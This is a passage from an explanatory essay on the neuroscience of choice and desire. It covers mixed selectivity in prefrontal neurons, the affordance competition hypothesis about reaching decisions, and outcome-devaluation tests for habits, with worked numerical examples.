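Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, tested whether real neurons provide this flexibility. Two monkeys saw two different objects in sequence, from a set of four, and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys then saw a second sequence and had to release a bar if it matched the first. In other blocks, they saw three objects at once and had to look at the two they remembered, in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test made 24 combinations.

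The researchers analyzed 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Many mixed the variables nonlinearly. One cell responded mostly when object A or D came second, but only if object C had come first and the monkey would have to look at the objects in order.

To find out whether such mixtures carried information on their own, the team added noise that made each neuron's average activity the same for both kinds of test. No single neuron then distinguished the tests by its average activity, but a linear readout of the whole population still could. This is possible because a readout can classify 23 of the 24 combinations correctly and still have the same average output for both tests, provided that it is far off on the remaining one. With fewer combinations, one such error lowers accuracy more. This fits the finding that the readout began at chance and improved as the monkey saw more objects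 and the number of combinations grew.

The team also measured dimensionality by counting what a linear readout could do. There are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to answer yes or no to each of the 24 combinations. If a readout can learn *N* of them, the dimensionality is

*d* = log₂ *N*

Simulated cells that each responded to only one variable gave fewer than eight dimensions, and so fewer than 256 of the 17 million. The estimated number of dimensions rose close to the maximum of 24 as the researchers added more of the recorded cells, and artificial cells modeled on them, to the readout.

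When the monkeys made mistakes in the task that required looking at the objects in order, the dimensionality fell. A readout could still identify both objects as accurately as when the monkeys were right. Only the nonlinear part of the mixing had weakened. The monkeys seem to have remembered the objects, but not in a form that the next stage could use. However, a lapse of attention might have caused both the fall in dimensionality and the mistakes.

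### The cost of keeping everything apart

High dimensionality can make it harder to apply learning to a new situation. In the picture example, let the third neuron fire at *k* × *rc*, where *k* sets how strongly it responds to the combination. Suppose a readout learns to tell the postbox from the lollipop under rule 1, weighting each neuron by the change in its activity between the two pictures. We then test this readout under rule 0.

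| Strength *k* | Angle between the picture directions under the two rules | Does the readout still work under rule 0? | Gap between the good and bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | Yes | 0 |
| 0.5 | 27° | Yes | 0.24 |
| 4 | 76° | No | 0.67 |

If *k* is 4, the postbox produces a total of 17 under rule 1, so the readout puts its threshold halfway, at 8.5. Under rule 0 the total is only 1, and the readout classifies the postbox as a lollipop. But a weak third neuron gives some of both benefits. If *k* is 0.5, the readout still works under the other rule, and a different readout can use a small gap to separate good pictures from bad.

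In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) found that monkeys' brains reach a compromise of this kind. Two monkeys learned whether to release a button or keep holding it after each of four pictures, and which two pictures would bring a reward for a correct response. After 50 to 70 trials, all these associations changed without warning. The monkeys usually got the next picture wrong, but then did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen since the change, so they must have worked out that the whole context had switched.

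The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Most of these splits are arbitrary, but one separates the two contexts, another reward from no reward, and a third releasing from holding. Just before a new picture appeared, a linear readout could recover most of the 35 splits of the previous trial's conditions in each area. The researchers then fitted readouts to some of the conditions and tested them on the others. Very few splits passed this harder test. Context and reward passed in all three areas, and the monkey's action passed in the two frontal areas.

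The format of the same information can also change within seconds. After the picture appeared, an ordinary readout of dorsolateral prefrontal activity identified the context about 90 percent of the time, but a readout fitted to only some conditions did no better than chance on the rest. In the same area and period, readouts of the expected reward and the planned action did generalize to conditions they had not been fitted to.

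When the monkeys were about to make a mistake, the code for context generalized less well in all three areas, but the accuracy of ordinary decoding did not change significantly. This suggests that the code's format matters for behavior, though the contrast is weaker than the difference in significance implies. In the anterior cingulate cortex, for instance, generalization fell by 0.065 and ordinary decoding by 0.053, and the main difference was that the estimate for ordinary decoding was much noisier.

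A general format can also develop with practice. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes monkeys learning a task with two sets of colors. Early in learning, the prefrontal cells that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to distinguish them in the other. By the end, the same cells tended to distinguish them in both, and a readout fitted to one set worked on the other. The evidence from people is more limited, but Springer Nature Communities' *The shape of our thoughts*, a post by researchers who recorded from the human brain, describes results suggesting that the hippocampus helps people acquire and use abstract knowledge quickly.

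### Cells that carry one variable

Some frontal neurons are more specialized. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of monkeys seems to contain distinct groups of cells for the offers, the value of the chosen option and the chosen juice. But a researcher who sorts cells into three bins will always get three groups, even if the cells don't form real categories. Onken, Xie and colleagues (*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, 2019) therefore grouped monkey neurons once by the similarity of their responses and once by the variable each cell followed, compared the results, and concluded that the groups were real.

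*Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion in rats. The rats judged a sensory stimulus while the researchers varied the reward sizes from block to block. As *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) explains, Hirokawa's team first tested whether the neurons' response profiles were more clumped than random mixing would produce, then identified the clumps and checked that they were stable. The clumps matched variables such as reward size, the rat's confidence and integrated value, which combines the two.

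Some of the cells in this experiment send fibers to the striatum, which helps to select actions. Hirokawa and colleagues found that these cells carried a lasting signal for integrated value alone. If an area mixes many variables but sends mainly value along one route, the structures at the end of that route don't have to separate value from the other variables.

A distinct group of neurons doesn't always encode just one variable, however. Kaufman and colleagues describe another experiment on the rat OFC in which the neurons fell into clear groups, but every variable the researchers examined could be read from every group. They suggest checking whether this is true of Hirokawa's groups as well.

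In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (2020), Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues found no sign of specialized cells in monkeys. They offered two macaques between zero and eight drops of juice for keeping their eyes on a point for several seconds. A monkey could refuse by looking away, and sometimes it accepted at first and gave up partway through. Among 410 single cells and small groups of cells, those that tracked the size of the offer were neither more nor less likely than chance to track the monkey's choice too. But the population as a whole represented the offer, the choice and the expected reward along different directions, which were at most modestly correlated. This is the two-neuron example on a larger scale, except that the offer signal appeared quickly and was gone by a second and a half after the offer, when the monkey still had most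 of its wait ahead.

It is unclear why one experiment on the monkey OFC found categories and another didn't. The experiments differed in their tasks, variables and statistical tests. Kaufman and colleagues note that whether a cell counts as mixed depends on how the experimenter describes the task. A cell that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward is mixed if those are the two variables, but pure if the variable is the option's expected value. The dimensionality of the population doesn't depend on this choice of variables.

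*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, preprint 2024; final version in Nature, 2026), the largest survey so far, analyzed 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex while mice turned a wheel to center an image and earn water. The researchers measured how strongly each neuron followed eight variables, including the side of the image, the mouse's choice, the reward and the movement of the whiskers. Neurons in the same region formed clusters only in primary sensory areas, such as those that first receive signals from the eyes. Elsewhere the response profiles merged into one another. In all the regions, though, a linear readout could separate more than 90 percent of the groupings the researchers tried.

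Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers, accepts that specialized neurons exist but calls them "the exceptions" in Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. The survey is also limited as a study of desire because the mice worked only for water and never chose between goods. None of the eight variables was therefore the value of an offer, and categories like those in the monkey and rat OFC might not show up in a task without such choices. Fusi acknowledges in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

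Some conclusions may hold whether each neuron encodes one variable or several. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that different layers of the mouse OFC carry different decision variables, and that the values probably compete in one deep layer. That analysis assumed that each neuron encodes a single variable. When the researchers later dropped that assumption, they still found that the layers carried different variables.

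### From mixed neurons to missing goals

Hardly any neuron is devoted to a single goal, but as with any code distributed across neurons, this counts against explicit goals only if each goal must have its own cell. In the two-neuron example, value can change while the side stays the same, a simple sum recovers the value, and the same sum works on both sides. Value therefore does well on three of the four tests, but the example doesn't settle the fourth, which is whether anything uses it.

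A simple readout must still be able to recover the population code, and a brain could fail to meet this requirement. The prefrontal cortex of the rats that had to remember a location through distractions may not meet it.

High dimensionality makes the test of readability easier to pass, perhaps too easy. If a population has the full 24 dimensions, a linear readout can pick out an arbitrary grouping, such as "A then C before one kind of test, or D then B before the other", as well as it can pick out the kind of test, though nobody would suppose that the monkey had a concept of that grouping. Decoding a goal from such a population is therefore weak evidence that the brain represents it as a goal. A readout that still works in a new situation is better evidence, because an arbitrary grouping has nothing in common across situations for the readout to use.

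There is also a limit to how many variables a population of neurons can distinguish. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations, and Tye and colleagues argue that no simple circuit has enough neurons to encode them all at once. They propose that brain rhythms and chemical messengers select which variables the cells mix at a given time. If so, a recording made while Amelia chooses a drink might contain no trace of her wish that her daughter finish school, although the same cells would encode it when she checks the homework.

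### What a decoder can find and the brain may ignore

Suppose that the only neuron that receives *f*₁ and *f*₂ adds them. When the juice is worth 4, the rates are 21 and 15 if it is on the left and 15 and 21 if it is on the right, so the sum is 36 either way. An experimenter who records both cells can always tell which side the juice is on, but the side has no effect on anything further along.

Bernardi and colleagues found something similar in an artificial network they trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were greater than 4. There are again 35 ways to split eight digits into two equal groups, and a linear readout of the network's last hidden layer could recover nearly all of them almost perfectly, though the task required only two. Those two were also the only ones for which a readout fitted to some digits worked on the others. So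 in this case, testing whether a readout generalized identified the splits the network was using, which testing readability alone could not do. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance what the network had to report, and nobody has that information for a brain.

A decoder has advantages that a neuron lacks. The experimenter fits its weights using the right answers and can give it cells from anywhere in the area. Rigotti and colleagues even combined neurons that they had recorded at different times. A real neuron receives signals from only some of those cells, through whatever connections it has. Fusi and colleagues assume that if a simple artificial network can read some information, the brain can too. That is a reasonable assumption about what the brain could do, but it doesn't establish that any neuron has the right connections. Kimmel and colleagues likewise show that fixed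 connections could extract the value of an offer from the monkey OFC, but they didn't trace any connections that do this. The rat cells that carry value to the striatum are better evidence of such connections, since they at least show where the signal goes.

Kaufman and colleagues call for experiments that change mixed activity instead of only recording it. Electrical stimulation has given some evidence that monkeys use value signals in the OFC, but a current excites all the cells near the electrode. With the two neurons above, this would raise the value. In a population where half the cells fire faster for better juice and half fire more slowly, the extra spikes would cancel out in a readout of value. A better test would excite some cells and quiet others, in the proportions that the readout uses, and see whether the monkey gave up more of another juice to get this one. The researchers would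 also need to change the activity by the same amount in a direction unrelated to value and find that the monkey's preference did not change.

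## Can competing action plans settle a choice without a central decision?

Competing action plans can, in principle, settle a choice without a central decision. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed in 2007 that animals choose between actions in the same brain areas that prepare and guide those actions, so no separate decision has to come first. He called this the affordance competition hypothesis, where an affordance is an action that the situation makes possible. The glasses on the table give Amelia two affordances, reaching for the juice and reaching for the water.

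On the traditional account, her brain works out what each drink is worth, selects the better one, and only then plans a movement to get it. *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions* (Cisek and Pastor-Bernier, 2014) describes a process in which these stages overlap. The premotor cortex and the parietal cortex, toward the top and back of the brain, contain maps of possible movements. Each movement that the scene allows produces a peak of activity in these maps, and the peaks inhibit one another. Meanwhile, the prefrontal cortex strengthens some peaks according to the rule in force, and the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum, strengthen some according to the expected reward. When one peak has suppressed the others, the animal moves.

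The areas are connected in both directions, so a bias that enters one area affects the rest. The choice depends on which areas first develop a bias toward one action that is strong enough to spread to the others. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier call the result a distributed consensus.

Cisek and Pastor-Bernier base their argument for this design on the choices that early animals faced. A mouse running toward an obstacle can keep going straight for a while, because it can still pass on either side. As it gets closer, it has to go left or right, and the effort each turn requires changes with every step. It has no time to finish deliberating before it moves. Animals also tend to come across goods one at a time, but they always have several possible actions. The circuits that link the cortex and striatum are at least as old as the split between the ancestors of mammals and birds, about 310 million years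 ago, so Cisek and Pastor-Bernier expect the layout of these circuits to suit choices like the mouse's. This makes the hypothesis plausible, but old circuits can acquire new uses, so the hypothesis needs evidence from recordings.

### Two plans that inhibit each other

A small example shows how such a contest works. Let *x* be the activity of Amelia's plan to reach for the juice and *y* the activity of her plan to reach for the water. The juice plan receives an input of 1.0 and the water plan an input of 0.8, and each loses half of the other's activity:

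*x* = 1.0 − 0.5*y*

*y* = 0.8 − 0.5*x*

The plans settle at 0.8 for the juice and 0.4 for the water. The inputs differed by 0.2 and the plans differ by 0.4, so the inhibition has doubled the gap, although nothing in the circuit calculated the difference between the inputs. Stronger inhibition widens the gap further:

| Strength of inhibition | Juice plan | Water plan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
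| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

At a strength of 0.8, the water plan falls silent and no longer holds the juice plan back.

Amelia's preference enters through the inputs. Suppose each glass contributes 0.6 because it is within reach, and her preferences add 0.4 for the juice and 0.2 for the water. If we swapped the last two numbers, she would take the water. Competition between the plans can amplify her preference but not produce it, so the 0.4 and 0.2 must come from somewhere else.

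In some versions of the theory, the competition between action plans plainly depends on a value signal. The computer model in *Dorsal premotor cortex is involved in switching motor plans* (Pastor-Bernier, Tremblay and Cisek, 2012) scales the prefrontal input to each plan by the absolute value of its target, using 0.3 for a low reward, 0.7 for a medium one and 1.0 for a high one. In the model from *A Biologically Plausible Computational Theory for Value Integration and Action Selection*, a "goods-value field" excites the competing reaches. Both models need values, although neither compares them before planning.

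The bias could instead be the sum of several influences. Amelia's 0.4 for the juice might consist of 0.1 from thirst, 0.2 from the expected sweetness and 0.2 from years of practice, minus 0.1 for the dentist's warning. If these influences reached the maps at different points, no signal before the plan itself would represent the total.

The juice plan's activity would be a poor substitute for that total. If ice made the water more appealing and raised its input to 0.9, the juice plan's activity would fall from 0.8 to 0.73, although Amelia wanted the juice as much as before. Moving the juice closer might raise the activity without making her want the juice more. The activity would therefore fail the test of separability, even though it directly affected what she did.

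### Two reaches in the premotor cortex

In *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, Cisek and Kalaska (2005) tested whether the brain prepares several movements at once. They showed monkeys two possible targets in opposite directions, and a later cue identified the correct one. They recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, the upper part of the premotor cortex, where many neurons fire most before a reach in a particular direction. Before the cue, 43 percent of the direction-sensitive cells involved in the task fired if either target lay near their preferred direction. Together the cells carried two signals, one for each reach. After the cue, the signal for the correct reach grew stronger and the other faded.

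The cue specified where those monkeys should reach, so the experiment did not involve a preference. In a later experiment, published in 2011, Pastor-Bernier and Cisek varied the reward. The border of each target indicated whether it would bring an average of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 drops of juice. When two targets were present, premotor cells fired more if their preferred target was worth more, and less if the other target was worth more. When only one target was present, its value did not affect these cells' firing.

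These cells therefore reflect how one option compares with another, rather than how much the monkey wants either. The equations above don't fully capture this, because a plan without a rival would settle at its input. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier describe the cells' behavior as a form of normalization, in which a plan's activity depends on its share of the total input. A single target gets a share of 1 whether its input is 1 or 3. If two targets have inputs of 3 and 1, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

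The value of the other target also had a greater effect when the targets were 120 or 180 degrees apart than when they were 60 degrees apart. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier consider this critical evidence. If the brain were only comparing amounts of juice, the distance between the targets should not matter. It should matter if movements compete, because an animal can compromise between two similar directions but not between opposite ones. However, another part of the brain could have compared the rewards first, and the premotor cortex could then have suppressed the reach the monkey had already rejected.

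The same cells also change their activity when the plan changes. In the 2012 study, which used one monkey, a target disappeared at the signal to move on a third of the trials with two targets. If the better target disappeared, premotor activity switched to the remaining one about 155 milliseconds after the signal, before the hand began to move at about 300 milliseconds. On some trials, especially when the monkey reacted quickly, its hand set off toward the missing target and then curved back. Pastor-Bernier, Tremblay and Cisek conclude that the circuit that selects a reach also helps to guide it. The choice between rewards could still have been made earlier, because the experimenters forced this switch by removing the target.

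### Where to reach and whether to move

When experimenters inactivated the main output of the basal ganglia, animals still selected actions correctly but moved less vigorously. This result complicates the many theories in which the basal ganglia select actions. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier suggest that the cortex may determine where to reach, while the basal ganglia influence whether to reach, run, or do nothing.

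Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The Urge to Decide and Act*, develop this into a theory of urgency. They propose that signals from the basal ganglia to the cortex control both how readily an animal commits to an action and how vigorously it then performs it. Some of the evidence comes from a guessing game that people and monkeys played in Cisek's laboratory. Fifteen tokens jumped one by one into either of two targets, one every 200 milliseconds, and players could guess at any time which target would end up with more. The longer they waited, the less evidence they needed before answering, as expected if a growing urgency signal pushed them to commit.

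Urgency can lead to action without making anything more desirable. Suppose Amelia reaches as soon as the activity of one of her plans hits 1.2. With inhibition at 0.5, her juice plan settles at 0.8, so she stays still. If urgency multiplies both inputs by 1.5, the juice plan rises to 1.2 and the water plan to 0.6, and she takes the juice. An experimenter who saw the activity build up before the reach might mistake the increased urgency for growing desire.

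### Choice signals across the mouse brain

If a consensus among many brain areas settles choices, signals related to the choice should be widespread. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, published by the International Brain Laboratory in 2025, reports the largest test so far, with recordings from 139 mice as they turned a wheel to center an image that had appeared on the left or right. Twelve laboratories inserted 699 probes and recorded 621,733 neurons and small clusters of neurons, including 75,708 clearly isolated cells.

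When a mouse saw an image, signals about it appeared briefly in visual areas. Activity related to the image then built up in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also encoded the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain. The International Brain Laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025) concludes that decision-making is distributed across many regions.

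The recordings alone cannot establish that conclusion. Choice signals would also be widespread if one small group of cells made every choice and sent the result to the rest of the brain. To test for such a group, researchers would have to find which regions carry the choice earliest and then silence them. Silencing is necessary because a region can carry a strong choice signal without being needed for the choice. Monkeys, for example, judged motion almost as well without the parietal area LIP, which carries such a signal.

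The mice were also judging where an image was, not which of two things they wanted. But the task does show that something other than value can bias a choice. When no image appeared, the mice still turned the wheel in the correct direction 58.7 percent of the time, because they had learned which side was more common at that point in the session. Both directions earned the same water, so the bias came from what the mice expected.

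### One plan at a time

The premotor evidence for parallel plans came mostly from averages over many trials, and averaging can make plans from different trials look simultaneous. Suppose a monkey plans to reach right on 75 percent of trials and left on the rest. The cells for each direction fire 20 times a second when the monkey plans that reach and not at all otherwise. Averaged over all trials, the cells for the right fire 15 times a second and the cells for the left 5. The monkey has only one plan on each trial, but the averages look the same as if it held a strong plan and a weak one together.

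Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, recorded more than a hundred neurons at once in most sessions with two macaques. This let them estimate the plan on individual trials. When only one target appeared, they correctly identified the coming reach 97 percent of the time in one monkey and 98 percent in the other.

With two targets, the averages again suggested two plans, but the single trials did not. In simulations of the monkeys holding both plans, 84 to 87 percent of the activity exceeded a threshold that single plans rarely reached. Only 6 percent of the real activity did so in one monkey and 3 percent in the other. Cisek and Kalaska had checked whether their monkeys were guessing one target and switching later. Dekleva and colleagues showed that this check fails if a monkey keeps favoring the same targets, as their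 own monkeys did.

The first plan also had lasting effects. It predicted where the monkeys would reach when they could choose freely. When a cue told them where to go, they still went to the wrong target on 16 and 27 percent of trials. In over 90 percent of these errors, they had kept to their first plan or gone back to it after seeing the cue.

Planning one reach at a time might also explain the reward experiment. If a monkey plans only the better reach, cells will fire more when their target is the better one, and a lone target will produce the same plan whatever its reward. The effect of the distance between targets could arise this way too. For example, a cell might fire 20 times a second for its preferred direction, 12 for a direction 60 degrees away and 4 for the opposite direction. Switching the plan from the preferred direction to the other target would then change the cell's rate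 by 8 if the targets are 60 degrees apart and by 16 if they are opposite, without any inhibition between plans.

The brain may still prepare two reaches at once in some situations. Dekleva and colleagues point out that their monkeys had plenty of time and nothing to memorize, so they had little reason to keep both reaches ready. The monkeys in the reward experiment had more reason to, because they could lose their preferred target at the last moment. In *Complementary encoding of priors in monkey frontoparietal network supports a dual process* (Suriya-Arunroj and Gail, 2019), monkeys learned the probabilities of two possible goals, and premotor and parietal activity varied gradually with those probabilities, as did the monkeys' free choices. Recording many neurons on single trials, in a task that rewards keeping both reaches ready, would show whether two partial plans can coexist.

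Finding only one plan in premotor activity would not show that the brain made a central decision either. The competition between plans might end before the first clear plan appears, or it might take place in another brain area. In both cases, premotor activity would show only the result of the competition.

### Reaching between two targets

Similar doubts apply to some well-known evidence from people. People who must start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct often aim between them, as Flanagan Lab's *Decision-making in action* describes. Many researchers took this to show that the brain prepares both reaches and averages them.

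Adrian Haith and his colleagues argued in 2015 that people may instead be following one sensible plan. If the targets are 30 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead, someone who aims down the middle must later turn by 30 degrees, while someone who guesses will turn by 0 or 60 degrees. If the penalty for a correction grows with the square of the angle, it is 900 for aiming down the middle and averages 1,800 for guessing. Aiming for the middle is therefore a good choice even for a person with only one plan, so the direction of the reach alone doesn't show whether someone is following one plan or averaging competing plans.

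Other human results are suggestive. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* reports that people took longer to start reaching when they had to choose between two targets, but found it easier to stop. The two plans may have inhibited each other, leaving both weaker, though a separate decision beforehand could also delay the start. Calderon, Van Opstal and colleagues (2018), in *Task-Relevant Information Modulates Primary Motor Cortex Activity Before Movement Onset*, found that information relevant to a choice affected activity in people's primary motor cortex before they moved. They also note that the hypothesis is plausible for choices between actions, but its relevance to human decisions is less clear.

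### Choosing the juice before the movement

Amelia can choose a drink without any glass in front of her, as when she orders at a café. Researchers call a choice good-based if the brain compares the goods themselves, and action-based if it compares the movements that would obtain them. In *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) tested choices in which one movement takes more effort than another, a case that seems to favor action-based choice.

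Two monkeys chose between offers of two juices, shown as sets of symbols. The color of the symbols indicated the juice, their number indicated the amount, and their shape indicated whether getting it would take a short or a long eye movement. The offers disappeared after a second, and a second later two targets showed the monkeys where to look for each juice. Until then, they knew how much effort each eye movement would take but not its direction. The monkeys slightly preferred less effort. Avoiding a long eye movement was worth about 0.17 units of the less preferred juice to one monkey and 0.33 to the other.

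When monkeys chose between juices, the neurons that encoded the choice, among 786 recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, did so well before the eye-movement targets appeared. The monkeys must have chosen a juice without comparing specific eye movements, since they could not yet plan any. Some neurons that encoded the value of an offer also combined the type of juice, its amount and the effort needed to get it. Effort can therefore be part of a good's value, and doesn't have to affect the choice through a movement plan.

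This is strong evidence that good-based choice is possible. But the experiment deliberately separated the juices from the movements, so it can't show what happens when both are in view, as they are at Amelia's table. Eye movements also differ from running around an obstacle, where the effort required keeps changing with the animal's position and speed.

*Should I stay or should I go?*, a review of goal-directed action, proposes a compromise in which the prefrontal cortex selects a goal and the movements that could achieve it then compete in the premotor and parietal cortex. Amelia would first settle on juice, and the competition would only determine which hand she used or which way she reached around the milk. This fits Cai and Padoa-Schioppa's findings in monkeys well, but it leaves the choice between the drinks to an earlier stage.

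### A consensus across levels

In 2012, Cisek proposed a different reconciliation, in which options compete at the level of goods and at the level of movements at the same time. The two levels influence each other until they agree, and neither always comes first.

Suppose *g* is the juice's lead over the water when Amelia's brain compares the drinks, and *m* is its lead when her brain compares the reaches. Negative numbers mean that the water is ahead. She prefers juice by 0.6, but the water is easier to reach by 0.2, and each level adds half of the other's lead to its own:

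*g* = 0.6 + 0.5*m*

*m* = −0.2 + 0.5*g*

The leads settle at about 0.67 and 0.13. The reach for the water started ahead, but the preference for juice reversed that, and she takes the juice. If we make the preference for juice 0.2 and the advantage of the nearer water 0.6, the leads settle at −0.13 and −0.67, so the water is ahead at both levels even though she began with a preference for juice.

In the second case, an electrode at the level of goods would detect activity favoring the water. An experimenter might conclude that Amelia reached for the water because she wanted it more, when in fact the ease of the reach had produced the signal. In a network like this, value signals recorded late in a choice may partly reflect the choice itself.

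The theory can accommodate Cai and Padoa-Schioppa's result, because competing movement plans could not influence the choice before the targets appeared. It can also accommodate a contest that begins in the premotor cortex when an animal has to move quickly. This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, unless it predicts the level at which the choice will emerge first in a given task. A good test would be to disturb the premotor cortex while a monkey weighs two juices with the targets in view. The signals for the chosen juice in the OFC should change before the monkey moves if the levels influence each other, but not if the choice of juice always comes first.

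### From reaching to careers

The hypothesis fits best when an animal's options are in front of it and the effort or risk of each depends on where that option is. Examples include reaching for a glass, dodging through a crowd, fleeing a predator and some foraging. A monkey that has found one fruit has to choose between picking it and moving on, which is closer to a competition between actions than to a comparison of two fruits. But the value of picking a small fruit also depends on the season and on what else the monkey might find, neither of which it can see.

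Pastor-Bernier, Tremblay and Cisek expect decisions at different levels of abstraction, including extremely abstract ones such as choosing a career, to share much of their mechanism, because evolution builds on what already exists. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier suggest that the architecture of simple decisions may have been repeated in circuits farther forward in the brain, which serve more abstract choices. That is a reasonable guess, but the recordings from monkeys making reaching movements don't test it.

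Amelia may have turned down a job in another city by phone, and saying "no" takes about as much effort as saying "yes". If two plans competed, they were something like "move" and "stay", and her brain had to represent them itself because nothing in the room corresponded to the new job or to her daughter's last years at school. Extending the hypothesis to such desires would therefore require inner states that stand for distant outcomes, whereas reaching for juice can rely much more on the sight of the glass.

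## What makes an action a habit, and how does outcome devaluation show it?

When Amelia reaches for the juice at breakfast, she may be acting on a desire for juice or only on a habit from years of practice, and the reach looks the same either way. Outcome devaluation distinguishes the two by removing the desire while leaving the effects of practice intact.

### Making the pellets unwanted

Christopher Adams published the classic demonstration in 1982. He trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, rewarding 100 presses in some rats and 500 in others. He taught some rats in each group to reject the pellets by following the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill. He then gave all the rats the lever again but delivered no pellets. After 100 rewarded presses, the rats that now rejected the pellets pressed less than the rats that still liked them. After 500,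 they pressed about as much as the rats that still liked them.

Experimenters have to make the rats ill away from the lever. If a rat pressed the lever, ate a pellet and then felt sick, it might learn to avoid the lever without thinking of the pellets at all. Control rats also get pellets and injections, but at separate times, so illness alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

Withholding the pellets during the test matters even more. If pressing still produced them, each unpleasant pellet would punish pressing, and even a rat that knew nothing about what pressing produces would gradually stop. Without pellets, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are now bad.

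Experimenters can also let an animal eat its fill of the food just before the test. This is quicker than pairing the food with illness, but a full animal may work less for any food, so they compare its behavior with how it behaves after filling up on a different food on another day. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that fullness may also shift an animal from habit back to goal-directed control, perhaps because feeling full acts like a change of surroundings. Researchers looking for habits therefore generally use illness.

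The length of the test also matters. Animals press less and less as they learn that pressing brings no reward, and the effect of devaluation is often largest at the start. A researcher who counts presses over a longer period may therefore find no difference and conclude that the animals had a habit.

### Belief and desire

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson made devaluation part of a test for whether animals have beliefs and desires. They proposed that an action is goal-directed only if it depends on the animal's knowledge that the action produces a certain result (the belief criterion) and on how much the animal currently values that result (the desire criterion). Devaluation tests the desire criterion, so researchers have had a behavioral test for desire for decades, though most describe it as a test for habit.

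In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) argue for a test that animals could fail. People see purposes everywhere, even in sunflowers turning toward the light, so researchers need a way to tell when an explanation in terms of desires is wrong. The experimenter has to change what the action leads to, or what the result is worth, because evolution has fitted animals' reflexes to their usual surroundings, and even a reflex looks sensible there.

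The matching test for the belief criterion is contingency degradation, which changes how far the result depends on the action. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use the standard measure of this dependence:

Δ*P* = *P*(result | action) − *P*(result | no action)

Suppose a press brings food 60 percent of the time and waiting never does. Then Δ*P*, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.6. If the experimenter starts giving free food 60 percent of the time when the animal waits, Δ*P* falls to zero, although the food is as good as before and just as likely to follow a press. If waiting brings food 90 percent of the time, Δ*P* is −0.3, and pressing reduces the animal's chance of getting food. An animal that presses because it knows what pressing does should now stop.

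Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that did not behave this way. It had learned that a small visual stimulus signaled food, and it pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked, so the stimulus stopped signaling food and the pecking died away. Once it stopped, the food came back, the stimulus signaled food again, and the pecking returned. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it revived the pecking instead.

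The pigeon also shows why one test isn't enough. A pigeon that is full might well peck less at a signal for food, much as the rats changed how they treated a lever that signaled salt when they suddenly needed salt. The pecking could therefore pass the desire test without being an action aimed at food.

An animal can also fail the desire test when it does have a desire. Dickinson and Dawson found that a switch from hunger to thirst changed what rats worked for only if they had previously tried the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might see no change and wrongly conclude that the rats were not acting on a desire. In the salt experiment, by contrast, the rats approached the lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. A need seems able to change how strongly a cue attracts an animal right away, but the animal may have to experience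 a goal in its new state before the goal's value changes.

Belief and desire also depend on partly different brain regions. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to hippocampal structures made rats insensitive to contingency but not to devaluation. Such a rat would stop working for food it no longer wanted, but would keep working even when the food came just as often without the work.

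### Why practice can detach an action from its result

Dickinson argued in 1985 that the animal's experience of the relation between pressing and food matters, rather than the amount of training itself. Early in training, an animal sometimes presses quickly and sometimes slowly, and it gets more food when it presses more. After long training it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences this relation.

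His explanation fits the effect of different payment schedules. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of paying. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after an unpredictable delay and the next press collects it. Suppose the chance is one in ten on the ratio schedule, the delay averages 30 seconds on the interval schedule, and the animal presses at random moments:

| Average time between presses | Rewards an hour, ratio schedule | Rewards an hour, interval schedule |
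|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 60 | 100 |
| 3 seconds | 120 | 109 |

Doubling the rate of pressing doubles the food earned on the ratio schedule but increases it by only 9 percent on the interval schedule. Animals on interval schedules become insensitive to devaluation sooner than those on ratio schedules, as Dickinson's explanation predicts.

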